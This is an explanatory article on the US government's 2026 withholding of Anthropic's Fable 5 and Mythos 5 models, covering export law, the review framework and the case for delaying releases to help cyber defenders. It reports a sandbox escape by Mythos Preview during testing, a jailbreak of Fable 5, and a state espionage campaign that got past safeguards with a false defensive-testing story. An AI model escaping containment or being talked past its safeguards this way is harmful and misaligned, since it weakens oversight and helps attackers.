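# Withholding a frontier AI model on national security grounds, and whether other countries would do the same

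## What it means for a government to withhold an AI model

A government withholds an artificial intelligence (AI) model when it keeps some or all people from using the model because of what the model can do. The US Commerce Department first used export law to do this in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to keep foreigners from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some people in the debate that followed misunderstood each other, because people use "withhold" for several quite different acts.

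### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) counts Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok among them. It calls the countries whose firms build such models "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and all other countries "dependent states". The frontier changes quickly, so a model that alarms officials one year may be ordinary the next, which limits how long withholding it can matter.

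Developers train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until it gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it or pass it on without asking the developer. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, another word for weights).

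Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell hosted access. Customers send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), and the provider's computers run the model and return only the answer. Hosted access is much easier for a government to withhold than published weights, because a provider can end it within hours, as Anthropic did, while nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

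Hosted access also lets the provider add safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. A jailbreak gets the model to answer requests that these safeguards should block. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the two models in the June order are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards on, and gave Mythos 5, with certain safeguards lifted, to a smaller group. A jailbreak of Fable 5 therefore brings a user closer to having Mythos 5, though Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much closer.

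### From whom, what, for how long, and who decides

Governments can withhold a model from narrow or broad groups of people. American export rules already restrict exports to military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia. The June order was much broader, covering every "foreign person" anywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations' definition of that term excludes lawful permanent residents, so Anthropic's paraphrase, "any foreign national", is slightly too wide. The order therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, but not her French colleague with a green card.

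A state can also limit a model to organisations it trusts, shutting out the general public at home and abroad. Two weeks after the order, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but ordinary Americans, like ordinary people abroad, still could not use it. In the most extreme case, only the government has the model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 creates a mild and temporary version of this by inviting developers to show certain models to federal agencies before anyone else sees them.

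An argument for withholding a model from one of these targets does not by itself justify withholding it from another. Someone may be sure that Russian military intelligence should not have a model that writes working attack code and still see no reason to take it away from a hospital in Denmark.

What a government withholds also varies. It may guard the weights so that no foreign power can run a copy. It may cut off hosted access, which stops people from using the model, though hosted access doesn't show them how it works anyway. It may try to contain the know-how for training and running such systems, much of which is in employees' heads. It can also withhold some of a model's abilities and leave the rest on sale. Fable 5, for example, returned to foreign customers on 1 July 2026 with tighter safeguards than before.

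Withholding also varies in duration. The review in the June executive order may last up to 30 days, according to HSF Kramer (2026), an international law firm, and the order against Anthropic lasted 18. A delay of a few weeks can be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair their software. A permanent refusal assumes that no equivalent model will appear elsewhere, which is a much bolder claim. The value of withholding depends on the lead time, which is the number of months until an equivalent model is available outside the withholding government's control. After that, withholding still burdens the people who obey it but denies very little to anyone else.

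Developers were withholding models well before governments took an interest. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages so that people would have time to assess each version. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the restricted releases of 2026 as a consolidation of that practice. In April 2026 Anthropic chose to limit its first Mythos model to a few dozen companies and the US government, but the June order took that choice away from the company.

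Some cases are hard to classify as either a company's decision or a government's. OpenAI reportedly limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 that month to a small group because the administration had asked it to, and HSF Kramer's lawyers question how voluntary such arrangements can be when a company that refuses may face an export control. RUSI's complaint applies to both companies and states: whoever sorts users into tiers should state the criteria and what recourse excluded users have.

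### The legal route in the United States

The June order relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations. Its basic tool is to require a licence for sending an item to a certain destination or user, or for a certain use. An exporter who sends the item without that licence breaks the law. A licence requirement has the effect of a ban for as long as BIS grants no licences, although it is not formally one.

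BIS usually imposes such requirements by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending a single company a confidential "is-informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no chance for public comment. BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says they often precede broader, public restrictions.

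Under this system, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a firm in Texas gives controlled chip designs to a visiting engineer from China, the law treats this as a shipment to China, since she can take the knowledge home. An order about exports could therefore apply to people in California, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

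The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in the listed countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) acknowledges that the models' reported abilities gave the worry about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that worry to justify a requirement that covers every foreign person in every country.

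The procedure was also disputed. Four members of Congress sent a letter asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, as they read the Act, is required before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was needed, S&P Global reported. In the government's view, then, a single department can withhold a model without consulting the others.

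### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government had tried once before to bring AI models under export law. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to the export control list, under entry 4E091. Open-weight models were exempt.

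The rule also sorted countries into three tiers, mainly to ration AI chips. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, eighteen close allies had preferential access. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, faced a near-total restriction. All other countries could import computing power up to a cap. This middle group included NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, and their placement there made the rule unpopular in Europe.

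Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its staff not to enforce it. Many accounts date the rescission from that announcement, but the rule stayed in the regulations until BIS removed most of it, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). When Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the regulations still contained an unenforced control on model weights, and the department relied on other provisions.

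### Whether hosted access is an export

Even a working version of 4E091 would have been a poor fit for the June order, because it controlled weights, and customers who use a model through an API never receive them. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary foreign users but would restrict the developer's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needs to fix the faults that worry the government.

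To reach customers, BIS had to treat the use of a running model as an export, which contradicted its own past guidance. In three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014), it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code changes hands. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reason: the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, because it does not reveal the technology. Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if BIS already had that authority. The bill had not become law by November.

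Commerce could reply that access to a hosted model still transfers the technology, only slowly, through distillation. A foreign laboratory that sends a stronger model enough questions can train its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code with great effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving the program to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why the rule should be different for access to a model.

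A more promising argument is that the model's answers can themselves be controlled exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If a model writes a working cyberattack, the text may qualify, and it certainly reaches the user. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. But it supports a control on dangerous outputs, while the June letter named the two models as a whole. To justify that on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

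BIS has since claimed authority over another kind of remote access, the renting of chips. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. The rule also deleted 4E091, which left the control list without an entry for model weights. BIS would probably have to issue a future order against a particular model by letter again, unless it publishes a new entry with a technical threshold, as Mayer Brown suggests it could.

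If hosted access is not an export, an American government that wants to keep foreigners from a model needs either a new statute or the developer's cooperation. If it is an export, BIS could apply the same reasoning to any cloud product that finds flaws in software, and a company could break the law merely because an internal tool passes a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Woodward and Rogoyski think that dependent states should not wait for the legal question to be settled. They argue that, whatever the answer, the events of June showed that an administrative order can remove a hosted model without notice, and allies had no exemption at first.

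### The two questions in dispute

People disagree about whether a government should withhold a model it judges too capable, and about whether any other country with such a model would do the same.

Supporters of the June order, such as David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, argue that the state must be able to stop the supply of a model when a jailbreak would put a cyber weapon in hostile hands. Opponents, including the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, in *The Fable Fiasco*, reply that all software has flaws and that a ban deprives cyber defenders of the tool they would use to fix them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a middle position. He wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessment and with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

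Woodward and Rogoyski argue that whoever produces frontier AI controls it, and that China could restrict its firms' future models just as the United States did. One reason to doubt that it would is that Chinese developers still publish the weights of strong models. RUSI sees this practice as an opportunity for Chinese soft power, and Beijing would have to end the practice to withhold models.

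## What the United States withheld in 2026

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld a model in 2026 before the government did. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within about a week it had said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an attacker in. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) summarizes the company's claims. In Anthropic's own tests, the model found vulnerabilities in all operating systems and all browsers, and it could reason about how weaknesses in different parts of a program fit together. When testers asked it to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky software, it got out and emailed one of its developers to tell him.

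Anthropic instead gave the model to a chosen group of organisations, under the name Project Glasswing. The group included banks, software makers and communications companies that together run much of America's critical infrastructure. Members could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

Soon afterwards, the White House reportedly refused to let Anthropic expand the group from about 50 organisations to 120. Accounts of the programme's size differ. Forrest writes that it grew from 20 members to 150 and that Anthropic later announced access for about 150 more organisations in 15 countries. If her figures are right, the refusal only delayed the expansion. The White House seems to have objected informally, without an order or a licence requirement, and keeping the model from everyone else was still Anthropic's decision at that point.

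### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May. According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, he rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, and privately signed a scaled-back version on 2 June. The White House published this version as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

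Trump's order gave his agencies 60 days to produce a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests would have a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building will count as covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the order sets no limit on how long the general public might wait after that.

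The order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Critics have quoted this sentence against the administration ever since, but read strictly, it only prevents agencies from using that section as the basis for a licensing power. It doesn't affect any powers they already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department turned to one of those laws ten days later.

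Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. Agencies had 30 days to start hardening government networks against AI-assisted attacks and to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and officials would share newly found vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. Trump also wanted covered models to reach defenders with few resources, such as rural hospitals and community banks. Three days later, in a separate memorandum, he told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order itself never defines a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary scheme does not cover major developers that decline to join.

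### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions that Fable 5 was not allowed to answer. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, published the Reuters story as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

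At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to export either model to any destination, or to give access to any foreign person inside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a critical account from a Washington think tank. That evening the company switched off both models for all customers worldwide but left its other models running.

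Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Lutnick named a kind of user he was worried about but, as far as the reporting shows, no incident, suspected customer or technical finding.

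### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter restricted foreigners, so its terms allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans. But Anthropic needed to know which users were American, and it said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

A typical account gives a provider an email address, perhaps a payment card, and a rough location from the internet connection, none of which shows citizenship. Blocking all connections from abroad would therefore have cut off many people who were allowed to use the models, such as an American on holiday in Rome, and let through many who were not, such as a German student in Ohio. To sort users properly, Anthropic would have had to collect and check passports or residence papers, and it said the order recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

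This is even harder with business customers, because their requests often reach Anthropic through company software, which shows Anthropic which company sent a request but not which employee typed it. Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls to check AI users' nationality. Anthropic had the same problem internally, since the directive also covered its foreign employees. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, noted that foreigners do so much of the frontier model work at all the big American laboratories that a general rule of this kind might make developing such models illegal.

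Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and faced the threat of prosecution, so it could be sure of complying only by cutting off every user. A few weeks' notice might have let it keep some customers, such as defence contractors that already screen their staff by citizenship. Any developer of a mass-market hosted model would in practice have to withdraw it if ordered to exclude foreigners immediately, unless the developer had already checked who its users were.

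### What prompted the order

All sides accept that the order followed a reported jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked, and the government heard about it. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* of 12 June said another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, but Anthropic understood the complaint to be about Fable 5. The official may have been using "Mythos" for the whole model family. Which model it was matters because anyone could use Fable 5, while only selected organisations had Mythos 5.

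The administration blamed Anthropic for the order. Sacks said publicly that the company had refused to fix the problem. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and a senior White House official told Politico the controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours pleading with the company. By this account, the flaw could have been dealt with quietly, and Lutnick used export law because Anthropic would not cooperate.

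Anthropic mostly disputed how serious the flaw was. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside firms had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a broad range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic conceded, as it had at the launch, that someone would probably find one eventually. It relied on making jailbreaks narrow or resource-intensive and on monitoring accounts to catch those that worked. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release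 anything.

Sacks and the unnamed officials were talking about Anthropic's conduct, while Anthropic was talking about the severity of the jailbreak. The company's statement of 12 June does not mention a request to pause or to make a repair, so it neither confirms nor denies the accusation that the company refused one. The officials did not publish anything that would let outsiders judge how dangerous the technique was. Both accounts could be true, with the jailbreak being minor and Anthropic being slow or dismissive when officials called. The claim that the government had approved the release does not resolve the dispute, because officials could have approved Fable 5 before 9 June and changed their minds when they heard from Amazon.

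Many specialists agreed with Anthropic about severity. By 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and the number later passed 100. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised the letter. In Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, he called Mythos probably the best model for finding bugs, but thought its lead over other models was smaller than people believed. He also held Anthropic partly responsible for its trouble, because it had promoted Mythos as far beyond every other model. Albergotti similarly argued that Anthropic had lobbied harder than anyone for the government to take AI dangers seriously, and that the government had listened.

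The third explanation is that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic and used foreigners as a pretext. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic was contesting the designation in court when Lutnick wrote his letter. Albergotti suggested that if the order reflected a real policy rather than retribution, other laboratories would soon face the same restrictions.

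### Partial approval and GPT-5.6

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June and were in touch with the government almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he had cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for its models.

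This letter set different terms from the first. Lutnick listed the approved organisations in an annex and let them give their foreign employees access. He also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Access now depended more on whether an organisation was listed than on a user's nationality, so Anthropic no longer had to check individuals. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so for a few days nobody could use the version Anthropic had made for the public, while approved institutions could use the one with fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government was more worried about unknown users than about the model's abilities.

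OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a small group of partners. It had planned a general launch, but said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request and had told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The company also said it did not think this kind of government access process should become the "long-term default", in a statement quoted by RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. On 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

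Lee (2026) writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the news about OpenAI answered the question of whether the government was singling Anthropic out or making policy for the whole industry. The news suggests that the June order was not purely revenge, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon and still had to wait. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received a legal order with criminal penalties after its own. Hostility might explain the difference, but so might timing, because the government could ask OpenAI to hold back a model that was not yet on sale, while Fable 5 was already in public use. The evidence is consistent with an administration that was worried about the cyber abilities of AI models generally and also had little patience with Anthropic.

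### The lifting of controls

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the rest of the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement that the two models no longer needed a licence for export, re-export or transfer, after BIS evaluated the "diversion risks now presented". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 had been unavailable to the public for 19 days.

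In return, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and confine Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that it also promised government testing before releases and a common framework with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Such a framework would have helped on 12 June, when the company and the government were arguing about a jailbreak and had no agreed way to rate its severity.

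The promise about Mythos 5 is the most revealing of these terms. After 30 June the model no longer needed an export licence, but foreign organisations still could not get it because Anthropic had agreed to withhold it from them. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* described the model as still limited to approved American institutions in July, and noted that nothing about the episode had appeared in the Federal Register, where the government normally publishes its rules. A private understanding had replaced the legal control on the more capable version, so outsiders have no published text to read and no obvious decision to appeal against.

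It is less clear why the government relented when it did. On 12 June an official told Axios that the models needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The timing fits that explanation quite well, since the June executive order's 30-day deadlines for defensive work fell on 2 July. But Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments and the new evaluation of diversion risks as the reasons. Officials have not published that evaluation or said how much of the hardening was complete.

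### The unpublished framework

In July the press reported that the White House wanted a say over which customers would receive new models first. Officials denied that the government approves releases. They are right that no statute or regulation requires American developers to ask permission, but their denial is harder to reconcile with what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI held that model back because officials asked it to, and the model became ready for a broad launch when they agreed.

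*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and that these powers together amount to licensing. Like HSF Kramer's lawyers, it doubts that the scheme is really voluntary, since every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of any check by Congress or the courts. A developer that refused a request and suffered nothing for it would be good evidence against the argument, but Anthropic is the only company known to have resisted, if the administration's account of June is right.

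The executive order had set 1 August as the deadline for the review framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August officials went through it with selected companies, and people briefed on those meetings described its contents to Axios the same day (*Scoop*, 2026).

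By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither term. Several parts of the administration share the review, and no single office is responsible for it. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, where only some employees may use them and detailed logs record who does. Officials encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the ones they plan to sell. This makes the tests more realistic, but a company then learns of an objection when it is nearly ready to launch and a delay would hurt it most.

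The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The government is therefore reviewing in advance the models it could most easily withdraw later, as it did in June, but not those that nobody can recall once their weights are public. There are reasons to exempt open models, such as helping American developers compete with Chinese ones. But the exemption leaves a large gap in the scheme's protection against dangerous abilities reaching hostile hands, and the gap will widen if open models catch up with closed ones.

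The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or on 13 October, when Conner (2026) discussed it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner wrote that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question of sharing matters most to allies, because a developer might have to choose between its understanding with the US government and a testing agreement with, for example, the British government.

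Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed tests of offensive cyber skill could help an attacker, and developers could train a model to do badly on tests they had seen. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether they face a review. A published screen would not have prevented the June shutdown, which took place outside the framework.

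### The position in early December 2026

By December the administration was working with the companies mainly through another voluntary arrangement, an accord on internal controls that President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Members of his AI task force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they set. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, and is to announce how it will stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance. None of these milestones determines which foreigners may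 use the models.

No export control on a named American model is publicly known to be in force, but one could exist without public knowledge because BIS can impose a licence requirement by confidential letter. The public learned of the June order within hours because Anthropic announced it. The review framework is in use but apparently still unpublished. At last report, in July, Mythos 5 was confined to approved American organisations. Lutnick withdrew the June controls without giving up the power he had claimed, and in his letter of 26 June he had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change".

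## The case for withholding

American officials who wanted to restrict Mythos and its successors argued mainly that doing so would give defenders time. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them gives an advantage to whoever has it first. If defenders have it first, they can fix the flaws before attackers know about them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026) that the country had "a moment in time" to find and patch its vulnerabilities with Mythos and so build "the strongest cyber fortress in the world".

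Ferren, who used to write cyber strategy at the Defense Department, describes this in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* as the White House's whole strategy after Mythos appeared. He opposes the June order because he thinks it wastes the opportunity, but he agrees that the opportunity exists and won't last.

The White House's alarm deserves some weight because it went against the administration's own preferences. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* recalls that Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day, and that Vice President Vance soon afterwards told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Fifteen months later the White House was planning to vet new models. Still, officials were relying partly on the word of the developer, Anthropic, which had warned in April that the fallout from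 Mythos "could be severe", as Albergotti noted.

### Why a delay helps defenders

An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test that the patch doesn't break anything, ship it, and wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average time to repair a flaw in the software sector at about 63 days. Shipping the patch also creates a danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. This used to take days or weeks, but with AI it can take hours.

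Landolt and colleagues treat the contest between attacker and defender as a game in which a laboratory decides how many weeks to withhold a new model from the attacker. Each week, each side attempts one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on its model. With Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and then a 26% chance per week of turning it into an exploit. The average wait for a step is one divided by its probability, so the attacker needs about seven weeks. A defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to ship a patch, and users then take further weeks to install it. But an attacker who still has the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly twelve weeks, so the patch comes out first.

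In this game, better models don't help defenders if attackers get them too. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders were hardly better off. When only defenders had Mythos Preview for 24 weeks, the frequency fell back to 0.27. Withholding the model from both sides gave defenders no lead over attackers. The argument therefore supports giving defenders a head start. The June order did not do this at first, because American defenders lost the models too.

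The 168-day figure is a rough estimate, because five simulated experts, all of them the language model GPT-5.1 playing different roles, supplied the weekly probabilities behind it. When Landolt and colleagues varied these probabilities, a head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which two models they compared. The conclusion that a head start is best is therefore more reliable than the 168-day figure.

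Some evidence also comes from real software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which could not get it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from an initial 1.4%.

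The exploited share fell because firms disclosed more vulnerabilities, while the number exploited did not change. The study is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that defenders prevented attacks. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the patches, or what attackers would have done if they had also had access to Mythos.

Withholding the model gave defenders time to find and repair flaws. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), and Mozilla repaired 271 in its Firefox browser. But repairs elsewhere were slow. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports only 75 patched vulnerabilities as of 22 May, a count that evidently excludes Mozilla's. Several maintainers of the affected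 software asked Anthropic to send them flaws more slowly. This backlog is a reason to delay public release, because attackers with the same model could find the flaws that are still open. It also suggests that a few weeks would not be enough, and that a longer delay would achieve little without more people making repairs.

### From one more flaw to a breach

*AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist editorial republished in The Straits Times, explains why even a small lead might matter. In its example, an attacker has version 5 of a model and a defender has version 4. If version 5 finds just one more vulnerability, the weaker side "will be compromised".

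A defender has to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. If version 4 finds 99 flaws in a hospital's software and the hospital repairs them all, an attacker using version 5 can still get in through a hundredth that only version 5 can find. Large organisations are more exposed because they run so many programs. If the newer model had a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw that the older one missed in any one program, an organisation with 50 programs would have a 92% chance of at least one such flaw, assuming the chances are independent.

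The editorial goes too far in saying that the weaker side will be breached. Outsiders may be unable to reach the flawed part of a program, and an intruder who gets in still has to reach something valuable without being noticed. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. One more flaw raises the risk of a breach by an amount that depends on the target's other defences, so the argument is strongest for organisations with few of them.

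### The GTG-1002 campaign

The argument also assumes that hostile states would use a model that runs on an American company's servers, and at least one apparently has. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it named GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the group built software around Anthropic's coding agent and told the model it was doing defensive security testing. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It explored networks, exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords, sorted the stolen data and wrote up what it had done. Human operators stepped in at only a few decision points.

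The group attacked about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and succeeded against a few. The model's output included exaggerated findings and made-up results, so the operators had to check it. Most of their tools were simple and openly available. The attack was new in how much of the work they could hand over to a model and how many targets they could attack at once.

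Supporters of withholding can reasonably conclude from this that a state doesn't need to steal a model's weights to use it for espionage, and that safeguards can fail against something as simple as a false story. They can add that a stronger model would probably fabricate less and succeed more often. Attempts are also getting cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65.

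The campaign is less helpful to their case in other ways. The account of what happened is Anthropic's own. The company could detect the campaign because the model ran on its servers, which is an advantage of hosted access. Anthropic did not offer its services in China, as Mosk notes, so the group had presumably already got around one restriction and might have got around a government order too.

Even so, officials seem to have worried about this kind of access in June. Ferren mentions reports that unauthorised people had got into restricted models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears about China in particular.

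### Why release is hard to undo

A government that withholds a model by mistake can change its mind, as Lutnick did after 18 days, but it may be unable to repair the damage if it mistakenly allows a dangerous release. This difference is clearest for open weights, because nobody can recall the copies. For that reason, the mathematical model that Commey (2026) uses to compare release policies in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds a one-off penalty for publishing weights, on top of the harm from ordinary misuse.

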